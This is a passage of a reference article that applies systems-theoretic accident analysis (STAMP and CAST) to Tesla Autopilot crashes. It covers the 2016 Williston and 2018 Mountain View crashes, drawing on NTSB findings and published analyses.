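# Systems-theoretic analyses of Tesla Autopilot and robotaxi crashes

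## How a systems-theoretic analysis of a driving crash works

Systems-theoretic accident analysis explains a crash as a loss of control over a system made up of the car, its software, the driver, the company that built the car and the regulators who oversee the company. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the underlying model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004 and expanded it into a book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Two methods are based on STAMP. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is for investigating accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is for finding hazards in a design before an accident happens.

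Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. A robotaxi, such as those that Waymo runs and Cruise used to run, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. After a crash of either kind, analysts who use STAMP ask which controls should have prevented it, who was responsible for them, and why they did not work, whereas public debate is usually about whether to blame the person or the machine.

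### Accidents with no broken part

Older safety engineering looks for chains of failures. For example, water gets into a tank, corrosion weakens the metal, and pressure bursts it. An engineer can prevent the explosion by breaking any link in the chain. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, a study of a 2014 explosion at a Dutch chemical plant, treats such chains as a special case. STAMP, the accident model behind CAST, also covers accidents that don't fit a chain, including those caused by design errors, poor oversight, decisions made under commercial pressure, and unplanned interactions between working parts.

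The standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the legs shook when they unfolded during the descent, which set off a false touchdown signal. Engineers expected the shaking, but nobody wrote it into the software requirements. The programmers had also chosen to start that part of the software early, to spread the load on the processor. The engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) stresses that every component did what its designers had specified.

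The handbook describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed when they disabled all of the company's cars on board. The ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks came.

Systems theory treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact and cannot be determined from any one part. A car's camera and brakes may work as specified and its driver may be licensed, but the car may still hit a parked fire engine because of how the three interact.

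### The control loop

The basic unit of a STAMP analysis is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a piece of software or an organisation, sends control actions to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The controller uses that feedback to build a process model, its picture of the process's current state. A person's process model is usually called a mental model. In software, the process model is a set of stored values, such as a list of the objects ahead of the car with their positions and speeds. Accidents often happen when the process model is wrong. In Leveson's plant example, an operator thinks that the catalyst is in the reactor when it is not. In the lander, the stored value for "on the ground" was wrong, so the software commanded the engines to shut down.

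Thomas uses four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, a way to observe the process's state, and a model of the process. According to Thomas, accidents happen when one or more of these conditions are not met.

Control loops are stacked in levels that together form the safety control structure. Regulators control companies, companies control managers, and managers control operators. Rules, designs and procedures pass down the levels, and reports pass up. Leveson draws the structure as two hierarchies, one for developing the product and one for operating it. She distinguishes her model from that of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which treats engineering and manufacturing only as inputs. The difference matters for cars because design decisions determine much of what happens on the road.

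A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The car does not brake for a stopped truck.
- The controller gives an action that creates a hazard. The car brakes hard on a clear highway with traffic close behind.
- The controller gives the action too early, too late or in the wrong order. Braking starts half a second before impact.
- The controller stops the action too soon or keeps it up too long. The brakes release while the car is still rolling toward the obstacle.

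### The five steps of CAST

Walsh and Schulker (2025) present CAST as five steps in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The analyst begins by assembling the facts and defining the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked car. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas count "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" as a hazard, but not "brake failure" or "distracted operator", which are possible causes of one. The matching safety constraint is that the vehicle must keep a safe distance, and a further constraint covers what must happen if it does not. Failure to keep a safe distance is a common hazard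 for machines that move. Walsh and Schulker reviewed 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found that failure to keep a minimum separation was the common cause of the injuries and property damage.

Next, the analyst draws the safety control structure as it stood at the time of the loss, including its control actions and feedback. The drawing also shows feedback paths that should have existed but did not.

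Most of the work is in the third step. The analyst starts at the physical process and moves upward. For each controller, the analyst writes down its responsibilities, the unsafe control actions it gave or failed to give, its model of the situation, and the circumstances that made those actions seem reasonable. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* go through Comair pilot Paul Nelson's study of the airline's Flight 5191, which lists no physical failures. The flight crashed in 2006 when its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and that runway was too short.

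The crew did not check the runway heading against the compass and had chatted when the rules required silence. Nelson looked beyond these errors and asked why they were so sure of their position. Construction had changed the taxi route, and their chart showed the old one. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from where they were, and they had the impression that lights were out all over the airport, so an unlit runway did not surprise them. Lexington had faxed Comair a notice, but Comair's process left it out of the flight papers. Higher up, the airport authority assumed that complying with federal guidelines made the airport safe enough. It also assumed that confused pilots would complain, but it had not set up a channel for complaints.

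Leveson's rule for this step is that people, with a few exceptions, do not do things they expect to cause an accident. She treats phrases such as "she should have" as signs of hindsight bias. The rule is harder to accept for an executive who profited from the risk than for a tired pilot. She keeps it for practical reasons: blame is a matter for courts, it leads people to hide information, and punishing someone does not change whatever made the action look sensible.

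In the fourth step, the analyst looks for flaws that run across the whole structure, such as poor coordination, a weak safety culture, or slow changes that nobody tracked. Walsh and Schulker give the example of a health system that used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. Its developers trained it on past insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were, and the Black patients it enrolled were sicker than white patients with the same score. Doctors, administrators and engineers each contributed to the problem, and none of them had data on how the algorithm performed in use.

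The last step is to make recommendations, which Leveson expects will often involve missing feedback. For example, one of Walsh and Schulker's four recommendations is to collect and publish the results of the algorithm's decisions, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see how it treats different groups. Another is to try dividing the work between doctor and machine differently, such as having the algorithm audit the doctors' decisions. Walsh and Schulker also warn that keeping a human in the loop does not remove the risk, because people trust algorithms too much and may share their biases.

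STPA applies the same reasoning to a design that has not yet failed. The analyst defines the losses, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions and works out scenarios that could produce each one. Leveson and Thomas write in the STPA Handbook that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. This claim deserves some caution because they developed the method and the handbook supports it only by referring readers to workshop presentations.

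### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Autopilot is at Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed while the human must supervise at all times. An automated driving system (ADS), which covers Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task in set conditions without a supervising human. Robotaxis are at Level 4, so the software must also bring the car to a safe state by itself when something goes wrong. The analysis therefore needs a different control structure for each type of car, even if both fail to detect the same obstacle. In a Level 2 car, the driver remains a controller even after an hour with nothing to do. A robotaxi has no driver, so those responsibilities fall to the software and to company staff who can assist remotely.

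The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, for which engineers designed the system. An ADS is supposed to stay inside its ODD. A Level 2 system's limits may appear only in the owner's manual, while the software lets the driver turn the system on outside them.

A Level 2 car uses driver monitoring, such as a steering-wheel torque sensor or a cabin camera, to judge whether its driver is paying attention. Companies can change this and many other features after sale through over-the-air updates, which send new software to cars remotely. These updates link development more closely to operation, and they can make a driver's mental model of the car outdated overnight.

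### A worked example: the stopped fire engine

The following crash is invented. A Level 2 car is travelling at 65 miles an hour on a highway at night. A fire engine is stopped in its lane, attending an earlier collision. The software does not detect the fire engine. The driver sees it from a long way off but expects the car to slow down, as it has behind other traffic all week. The driver realizes that the car won't slow only a second before impact, and brakes too late.

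The loss is injury and damage, the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from a stopped vehicle, and the constraint is that the car must keep that distance. The brakes worked and would have stopped the car if either controller had applied them in time.

Software controls the car's motion through steering, power and brakes, and the cameras and other sensors supply the feedback. Light from the fire engine reaches the camera, but the fire engine is not on the software's list of objects. Thomas gives a fixed form for describing the resulting unsafe action, which names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action and the context. In that form, the failure is "the Level 2 software does not provide the brake command when a stopped vehicle is in the lane ahead." The engineers may well have had a reason for this, since radar returns from stationary things come mostly from signs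 and bridges, and a system that brakes for all of them will brake needlessly many times a day.

The driver, in turn, controls the software and can override it with the pedal or switch it off. On Thomas's checklist, the driver has the goal and the power to act but is weak on observation. The driver can see the fire engine but can't tell from the car's silence whether the software is tracking it or has missed it. Every uneventful trip has strengthened the driver's belief that the car will brake, and the car gives no feedback when the software reaches its limits.

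The software also controls the driver's attention, in a loop that runs the other way, through chimes, warnings and finally a refusal to continue. If its feedback is torque on the wheel, a resting hand will register as an attentive driver. The software then gives no warning because its process model represents the driver as supervising. It has no information about where the driver is looking or what the driver expects. A cabin camera would narrow this gap, but a driver can watch the road and still be waiting for the car to act.

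The company sits above all of these. It decides where the software may run, what the manual and advertising lead drivers to expect, how the monitoring works and when to send an update. It gets feedback from vehicle data, complaints and crashes. Suppose that on a hundred earlier nights drivers braked just in time for a stopped vehicle. Unless someone at the company looks for those cases, they will look like ordinary driving, and managers can go on believing that drivers supervise according to the manual.

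The driver and the software both control the brakes. The driver waits for the software to brake, while the software's designers accepted that it would miss some stopped vehicles because a driver would be watching. Leveson singles out this kind of mismatch, in which controllers work on the same task with different models of what the system is doing. Telling drivers to pay attention would not change any of the control loops. The analysis would instead recommend changes such as a display that marks which vehicles the software is tracking, monitoring that follows the driver's gaze, a block on using the system outside its ODD, and routine searches of fleet data for late braking.

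### Above the company: the American regulators

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Its main control over software that meets every standard but proves dangerous therefore comes after sale. It can open a defect investigation, demand data and, if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety, require a recall, which for software may be an over-the-air update. It gets feedback from owners' complaints, manufacturers' reports and, since 2021, reports of certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and ADS, which a Standing General Order requires companies to submit.

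The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs selected crashes in great detail and recommends changes to companies and to NHTSA, but it cannot order them. In STAMP terms, it supplies some of the best feedback in the control structure but has almost no control actions.

States add another layer of oversight for cars without a human driver. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test these cars, first with a safety driver and then without one, and to deploy them to the public. It can also suspend or revoke those permits. The California Public Utilities Commission issues the permits a company needs to carry passengers and charge fares. A robotaxi company with paying customers therefore answers to both agencies and to NHTSA. A Level 2 car does not need these state permits because, legally, a human is driving it.

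### Which crashes analysts have studied this way

Few published analyses apply STAMP or CAST by name to these crashes. Two apply STAMP to the 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot struck a truck's trailer. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a report for Britain's RAC Foundation, applied eight methods to the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The report puts the CAST analysis in an appendix and includes AcciMap, a method derived from Rasmussen's work, in the main text. Thomas draws a control structure for a self-driving car with safety drivers, but as a teaching example rather than a crash study. The entries from October 2023 to January 2026 on MIT's list of STAMP publications include CAST studies of a laboratory-testing error, a helicopter type and a Navy shipyard, but none of a road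 crash. Other work examines many of the same factors without using STAMP or CAST. The NTSB's investigations of Tesla crashes consider the driver, the company and the regulator, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has written about the 2023 Cruise crash with similar breadth.

For most Autopilot and robotaxi crashes, a STAMP account has to come from official findings reread in STAMP terms, which makes it weaker than a CAST analysis done during the investigation. Leveson had this problem when she analyzed the Moerdijk accident from the Dutch Safety Board's report. The investigation had closed, so she could not get much of the information that CAST calls for, and she wrote in the questions that investigators using the method would have asked. Crash reports tend to cover what a company did more fully than why its managers thought it safe, and CAST's third step depends on those reasons.

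## The 2016 Williston crash: two analyses using STAMP

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the driver, who was alone in the car. Researchers have called this the first death in a car running on Autopilot, although *Drivers' Reactions to Automated Vehicles* (Stanton, 2020) lists an earlier fatal Model S crash, at Handan in China on 20 January 2016.

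Stéphanie Alvarez's doctoral thesis and a workshop paper by five German researchers, both from 2017, apply CAST to the Williston crash. The NTSB investigated the crash in far more detail without using STAMP, and comparing the two studies with its findings is the best way to judge what the method adds.

### Forty-one minutes

The main source on the trip is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The driver was 40, had bought the car new in 2015 and travelled often for work. He had finished a job at Cedar Key and set off at 3:55 p.m. for the next one, in North Carolina. His family said he had slept well that week, and blood tests found no alcohol or drugs.

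The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. In those 37 minutes the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. Autopilot used torque on the steering wheel as a stand-in for attention. If it sensed none, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", then sounded a chime, then a louder chime, then showed a final message, and then stopped the car in its lane with the hazard lights on. A driver could restart the sequence at any point by touching the wheel. On this trip the car displayed the first message seven times and went on to the first chime six times, but never reached the louder chime. The longest stretch between alerts without a detected hand was nearly six minutes.

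About six and a half minutes before the crash, the driver slowed almost to a stop near the town of Bronson and took over. He soon turned Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, back on. At 4:34:21 he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit. The car recorded no further input from him in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

The truck was coming the other way, and its driver turned left through the median and across the car's two lanes, toward a local road. It was a clear afternoon, the road was dry and the sun was behind the car. A motorist following the truck told investigators that nothing blocked the view between the two vehicles, and that he had thought the Tesla would need to slow down. NTSB investigators calculated from the vehicles' speeds and simulations of the truck's path that the car's driver had at least 10.4 seconds to see the truck and act.

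Neither he nor Autopilot braked or steered. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed beneath it, shearing off the car's roof. It then ran through two fences and into a utility pole, travelling about 910 feet in all after the first impact. The car's records contain no sign that the software had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both enabled, but neither responded. Investigators found no fault in the brakes, steering or suspension beyond the damage from the crash.

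### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

The NTSB distinguished "hard" constraints, which the car imposed automatically, from "soft" ones, which Tesla conveyed through the owner's manual and on-screen messages. In the manual, Tesla said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps. It also said drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The section on driver assistance was ten pages long and contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

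The software's restrictions were looser. It classed roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred", and roads without a centre divider were non-preferred. The first part of the trip followed State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road, where the software let drivers use Autopilot at up to 5 mph over the limit. The crash happened on US-27A, which has a median but also has crossings like the one the truck was using. The software classed that road as preferred and would have allowed 90 mph. Neither road had limited access. The type of road also did not affect how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes, and later if the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below, the car gave no such warning unless it was cornering hard.

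The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to "overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against. The NTSB addressed recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA, six carmakers and two trade associations, and one concerned keeping such systems within their operational design domain (ODD).

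The report already looks well beyond the driver. Any claim that STAMP finds what a conventional investigation misses has to be measured against it.

### CASCAD and the problem of transition

Alvarez (2017) used STAMP in *Safety benefit assessment, vehicle trial safety and crash analysis of automated driving* for three tasks that carmakers face when they automate driving. According to her abstract, she was concerned that road safety concepts may not suit automation, which changes how people and machines interact at every level of the road system. To help estimate the safety benefit of a motorway-driving system, she identified the crashes it could affect and used STPA to generate questions about its influence. To keep road trials of automated cars safe, she ran two STPA analyses, one macroscopic and one microscopic, and organised the results into a framework.

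Alvarez's third task was crash analysis, for which she developed CASCAD. It extends CAST with elements from existing road-crash analysis methods and new guidance for crashes involving automated driving. CAST's questions are not specific to roads, so analysts have to decide for themselves what to ask about a driver's glance or a lane marking. Road-safety researchers already had more specialised tools. DREAM, the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method, gives investigators a fixed set of contributing factors to choose from, and the French researcher Pierre Van Elslande had studied how drivers' mental functions fail before a crash. Alvarez's bibliography includes both, but her abstract does not name the methods she borrowed from.

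She tried CASCAD on the Williston crash, using the available information. The abstract describes this as an illustration but does not list the controllers she drew or what she found at each level, so it supports only the conclusion that an analyst can apply an extended form of CAST to a Level 2 crash from the outside. To determine whether CASCAD reveals more than ordinary CAST, other analysts would have to apply both methods to the same crash, because the inventor of a method is likely to get more out of it than anyone else.

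*Evolution Issues of Automated Driving Functions by Application of Systemic Accident Analysis* (Hosse, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is a CAST study that was presented at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2017, six months before the NTSB adopted its report. It treats the crash as an example of the problems that arise in moving from unaided driving to higher levels of automation. In their summary, the researchers write that fatal accidents happen when drivers start to trust the technology and neglect their duties in a car that is not yet fully automated. They also describe the levels of automation and the social side of automated driving in more detail, and wanted to start a discussion about whether STAMP can be applied to automated driving systems. Like Alvarez's, the summary does not describe a control structure or give findings for each level.

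The idea of a transition can be put in control terms, though this version is not from the workshop paper. In an ordinary car, when the driver stops paying attention, the car soon drifts toward the line or closes on the vehicle ahead, and the driver looks up. This gives the driver feedback about their own attention as well as about the car. Autosteer and adaptive cruise control remove most of that feedback, so the driver can look away for a minute and find that nothing has happened. The driver now supervises a controller instead of controlling the car, but still has habits from years of ordinary driving, when a car going straight at a steady speed meant that somebody was driving it.

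### The crash as a set of control loops

The two summaries do not describe the control structure, but the NTSB collected enough facts to reconstruct much of it. This section interprets those facts in STAMP terms, which the NTSB did not use. No published CAST study supports the conclusions below.

The hazard was a car failing to keep a safe distance from a vehicle crossing its path. The truck driver, the software and the car's driver could each have prevented it.

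The truck driver's turn across the lanes in front of an oncoming car was a control action that created the hazard. An analyst using CAST would ask why the turn looked safe to him. He refused the NTSB's requests for an interview, so his reasons are not on record. He may not have seen the car, or he may have judged the gap by the 65 mph limit, in which case a car doing 74 would have arrived sooner than he expected.

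The software did not command braking while a trailer was crossing the lane ahead. Its process model had contained no vehicle in front of the car for the previous 1 minute 35 seconds, so holding 74 mph was correct according to that model. Nothing in the software had broken, just as nothing had broken in the Mars Polar Lander.

The car's driver did not brake or steer, although the car had warnings meant to keep him attentive. According to NTSB investigators, all seven times the car detected his hands on the wheel came after a visual alert or a chime. Each response satisfied the software, which measured torque on the wheel, but safety required him to watch the road. Because the alerts stopped as soon as he touched the wheel, he had repeated evidence that a brief touch was enough. The warnings worked as designed throughout the trip without requiring him to supervise the car more closely.

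He also had no way to tell from the car that it had not detected the truck. The blue icons on the instrument panel correctly showed that cruise control and Autosteer were active. Something else may have distracted him. The NTSB found no evidence that he was using a device, but its examination of his phone and one of his laptops was inconclusive because they were damaged.

Tesla was above both the software and the driver in the control structure. It had specified where Autosteer should be used but left the driver to enforce that constraint. The problem went beyond the manual, because the car already classified roads using a commercial map source and limited speed accordingly. Tesla could have used road data to restrict Autosteer as well. CAST's third step would try to find out why it chose not to, but the crash record does not include the reason. There could be ordinary reasons. Map data may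 be wrong or out of date, a system that switches off at the end of a divided road could surprise the driver, and customers might resent being unable to use Autosteer on roads where it seems to work well.

Tesla could also have known how drivers were using the system, because its cars recorded speed, steering and the state of the automation, and periodically uploaded the records. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at the company was looking for long hands-off stretches before May 2016. Tesla could also act quickly. In September 2016, about four and a half months after the crash, it sent the whole fleet a software update that warned drivers sooner and, after three warnings, switched Autosteer off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

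The regulators were slow to learn about the crash, and most of what they learned came through Tesla. Tesla reported it to NHTSA, which sent crash investigators to the car on 22 June. The NTSB found out when NHTSA opened a defect inquiry on 28 June, seven weeks after the death. By the time NTSB investigators started work, the truck's tractor was back in service, and they did not examine it. The Tesla did not have the standard kind of event data recorder that outsiders can read, and no rule required one. Investigators therefore relied on Tesla and its proprietary software to extract and interpret the car's records. In the control structure, this means that Tesla operated the feedback channel its overseers relied on. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, but noted that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

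Accounts of Autopilot tend to leave out another branch of the control structure, the one that supervises the truck driver. Truck drivers answer to a motor carrier, and carriers answer to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which limits drivers' working hours and requires drug testing. The carrier in this case, Okemah Express, had one truck and one driver, who owned the company and was therefore responsible for supervising himself. Roadside inspectors had checked him 18 times and found breaches of the hours rules in 11 of those inspections. The federal agency had flagged the carrier for these breaches for a total of more than three years and had sent it a warning letter in 2011. After the crash, the carrier did not carry out the drug test that federal rules require. Florida police had a blood sample taken, which contained THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, although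 the officers at the scene saw no signs of impairment.

This part of the structure looks weak, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the collision. The truck driver's logbook shows eight hours in his sleeper berth the night before. His last phone call ended 25 minutes before the crash.

### A root cause and seven barriers

Uluğhan Ergin, a psychologist at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, analyzed the same crash with older methods in *One of the First Fatalities of a Self-Driving Car* (2022). He worked from *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a report that a contractor wrote for NHTSA after examining the car and the site. He used "Five Whys", in which the analyst asks why the accident happened, then why that cause arose, and so on until reaching a root cause. He also used barrier analysis, which lists the safeguards that should have stopped the accident.

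Ergin asks why the crash occurred, then asks why again of each answer. The crash occurred because the Tesla's driver made no attempt to avoid the truck, and he made no attempt because he failed to see it, despite a clear view and enough time. He failed to see it because he was distracted and unaware of his situation. That was because the automation had left him with too little to do and he had come to rely on it too much. He relied on it too much because he had not been sufficiently informed, or was not aware, of its limits. Ergin identifies this as the root cause and concludes that manufacturers and state campaigns should do more to inform drivers.

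In the barrier analysis, Ergin identifies seven safeguards and judges that all of them failed: the speed limit, the driver's awareness, the disengagement warning, control of the wheel, forward collision warning, steering or braking by the driver, and automatic emergency braking. Ergin also recommends that carmakers find a more reliable way to make a driver take over, since the disengagement warning had not gone off in the last few minutes before the crash.

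The inventory is useful, and Ergin notes that the driver's state of mind can only be inferred. But both tools push the explanation toward the driver. Four of the seven barriers are things he should have done or a speed limit he should have kept. The chain of whys stops at what he did not know, though Ergin could have gone on to ask who was responsible for informing him and why the information did not reach him. The NTSB's facts also fit poorly with the root cause. The manual told him to keep his hands on the wheel, and the car prompted him to do so seven times in 37 minutes. He may well have misunderstood the system's limits, but he was warned. The warnings required too little of him, and a public information campaign would not have changed that.

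The two accounts also treat the collision warning and emergency braking systems differently. Ergin lists them as failed barriers, but notes that NHTSA's investigators found no performance anomalies in them and suspected that the truck's crossing path and the shape of the road were to blame. The NTSB discusses them under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash". In control terms these descriptions are compatible, because the systems were not faulty and the driver was the only controller assigned to brake for a crossing trailer.

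Judging by their abstracts, the systems-theoretic analyses name very few causes that the other accounts lack. Hosse and colleagues name one cause, a driver who trusts automation that still needs supervision. It also appears in the NTSB's probable cause and in Ergin's chain, although Hosse and colleagues presented it months before the NTSB did. The NTSB lists the truck driver's failure to yield first, Ergin mentions it but sets it aside, and neither CAST abstract mentions it. The NTSB treats Autopilot's permissive design as a contributing factor, while in Ergin's study it appears only as a warning that came too late.

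A STAMP reading mostly adds a different account of how these facts are connected. It adds little about the driver's brief touches on the steering wheel, because the NTSB had already made the measurement of driver engagement one of its safety issues and judged steering-wheel torque a poor surrogate for it. Its contribution is clearer at higher levels of control, where it treats the self-supervised trucking company and the car whose data only its maker could read as similar weaknesses, because in both cases the overseer depended on the party it was overseeing. Investigators who did not use STAMP collected all of the underlying facts.

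### Objections to using CAST on this crash

The analysts had only public documents to work from. When Hosse and colleagues presented their study, the NTSB had not yet released its 538-page docket of preliminary information, which came out about three months before its September 2017 meeting. For the crash itself, Alvarez's bibliography includes NHTSA's closing summary and newspaper coverage. Neither team could ask Tesla's engineers why they chose a five-minute interval, as CAST's third step requires. Without the answers, an analyst is tempted to assume a motive that fits the outcome, such as haste or marketing pressure.

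Defenders of CAST can reply that it makes the missing information visible, as Leveson's list of unanswered questions did for Moerdijk. For Williston, the list would include what Tesla's staff knew about hands-off driving across the fleet, why they sorted roads into divided and undivided, and what the truck driver saw. This is an advantage over a chain of whys, in which the analyst has to fill each gap to reach the next link. But the list doesn't answer the questions, and a CAST diagram made by outsiders will still be most detailed about the driver and least detailed about the company, which is the bias the method was supposed to correct. More access would not have solved everything, since even the NTSB, the official investigator, needed Tesla to decode the car's records.

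CAST also does not rank the causes it finds. An analysis of Williston could list a dozen contributions, from the truck driver's turn to the missing data recorder, without indicating which mattered more. A regulator with a limited budget would reasonably want to know which to address first. The NTSB does separate the probable cause from contributing factors, and Ergin names a single root cause.

Percentage weights for the causes of a single crash don't mean very much. There would have been no collision if the truck driver had waited, and probably none if the car's driver had looked up in time. When an accident needs both failures, there is no sensible way to assign 60 per cent of it to one and 40 per cent to the other. It is more useful to ask what each possible change would have done. For example, Tesla's software update of September 2016 still allowed two minutes without hands on the wheel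 when there was no vehicle ahead. The driver last adjusted his speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, so if he had touched the wheel then, the new version would not have warned him in time. The update's rule that switched Autosteer off after three warnings could have made more difference, because he received seven. But under that rule he might have touched the wheel more often and watched the road no better.

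That comparison ranks two fixes without weighing causes, and CAST allows it when analysts make recommendations. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because ranking fixes across a national fleet takes data about many trips, including those that ended safely. No study of a single accident can supply that data. The NTSB listed safety metrics and exposure data (how far and where people drive with the automation on) among the issues the crash raised.

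The objection I find hardest to dismiss, if a reference work may be allowed a preference, concerns the edge of the diagram.

A control structure with every box filled in looks complete, so readers can easily forget that someone chose which boxes to include. Alvarez and Hosse et al. both analyzed the Williston crash because they were interested in automated driving. An analyst with that interest will naturally put Tesla, its software and its customer at the center, and might put the trucking company and the agency that oversaw it at the margin or leave them out.

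The trailer might also be missing from the control structure. The driver died of head injuries consistent with contact from the collapsing roof, and the car's headrests were at least 3.5 inches higher than the trailer's lower edge. The airbags did not deploy until the car hit a utility pole, 8.4 seconds after it struck the trailer. If the analysis defines the loss as the death rather than the collision, the structure should include whoever sets the rules for side guards on trailers. The NTSB discussed side guards among the factors that did not affect the crash. An analyst could dispute that finding, but only because the NTSB's report covered the subject.

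Ergin concedes that barrier analysis has the same weakness, because the researcher decides what counts as a barrier and someone from another field might choose differently. CAST partly guards against this by having the analyst first write down the hazard and the constraint. Critics can then object if the diagram omits a person or body with the power to enforce that constraint. A chain of whys lacks this check because its boundary is wherever the analyst stopped asking.

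A stronger safeguard would be to have separate teams analyse the same crash and compare their control structure diagrams. Williston nearly provides this test, since Alvarez and, separately, Hosse and colleagues applied versions of CAST to it within a year. Their abstracts do not include the diagrams, so the comparison would require going through the full control structures box by box. The controllers that only one team included would be the most informative.

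## The Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes: driver monitoring and limits on where Autopilot works

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find a better way to sense whether a driver is engaged, and to stop their systems from running outside the conditions they were designed for, known as the operational design domain (ODD). Within 18 months, at least two more drivers had died with Autopilot on. At Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and toward the end of a concrete barrier while the driver was probably playing a game on his phone. At Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 drove under the trailer of a crossing truck, much as the car at Williston had. The Mountain View crash is mostly relevant to driver monitoring, and the Delray Beach crash to the ODD.

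The facts of both crashes come from NTSB investigations, which did not use STAMP. The descriptions of controllers and feedback below are this report's interpretations of those facts unless an author is named.

### Six seconds on US-101

The main source on Mountain View is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was heading south to work on his usual route. He was in the carpool lane, second from the left, and the lane to his left was about to leave the highway for State Route 85. Where the two lanes separated, the white line between them split to form a gore, a triangle of pavement that vehicles are not supposed to enter. The gore was 630 feet long and widened to about 17.5 feet, where the barrier began. It had no stripes inside it, and the line along its right edge had faded.

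The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, 10 mph over the limit, and had chosen the shortest following distance. A sedan ahead held the car to about 65 mph.

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to the barrier's cushion | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 s | 64 mph | 560 ft | Autosteer turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees left, toward the gore. The sedan is 82 ft ahead. |
| 4.9 s | 63 mph | 466 ft | The steering is almost straight again. The car still detects the sedan. |
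| 3.9 s | 62 mph | 375 ft | The car is fully inside the gore and no longer detects a vehicle ahead. |
| 2.9 s | 62 mph | 284 ft | The car has begun to speed up toward 75 mph. |
| 1.9 s | 65 mph | 190 ft | It is still accelerating. |
| 0.9 s | 68 mph | 92 ft | It is still accelerating, with a slight steer to the left. |
| 0 s | 71 mph | 0 ft | The car hits the cushion. |

The driver did not brake or steer, forward collision warning gave no alert, and automatic emergency braking did not activate. Tesla had designed both systems to recognise vehicles, and NHTSA's tests of such systems used only vehicle-shaped targets at up to 45 mph. The collision spun the car and tore off its front end, and two other cars then hit it. Bystanders pulled the driver out before fire engulfed the wreck, but he died in hospital.

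The Tesla accelerated because it had steered out of its lane. The sedan stayed in that lane, so it dropped out of the Tesla's process model, and nothing else was keeping the Tesla below 75 mph. In a similar crash two months earlier in Culver City, California, a Tesla on Autopilot was following a vehicle that changed lanes to get around a parked fire truck. The Tesla's lane then appeared clear, so it sped up and hit the truck at 31 mph.

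At Williston, the software failed to brake when safety required it. At Mountain View it also failed to brake, but first it created the hazard by commanding the car to steer left and accelerate. A driver supervising this kind of system therefore has to catch wrong commands as well as missing ones.

NTSB investigators could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. Tesla's engineers thought it had probably lost its prediction of the lane for a moment, or had picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was low and slightly to the left of the car's path, but investigators who drove the route a few days later found only minor glare and could see the lines. The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations of the vision software. Tesla had released a new version on 14 March, designed partly to read faded markings better, and tried 13 times to send it to this car,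 but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. Nobody knows whether the new version would have kept the car in its lane.

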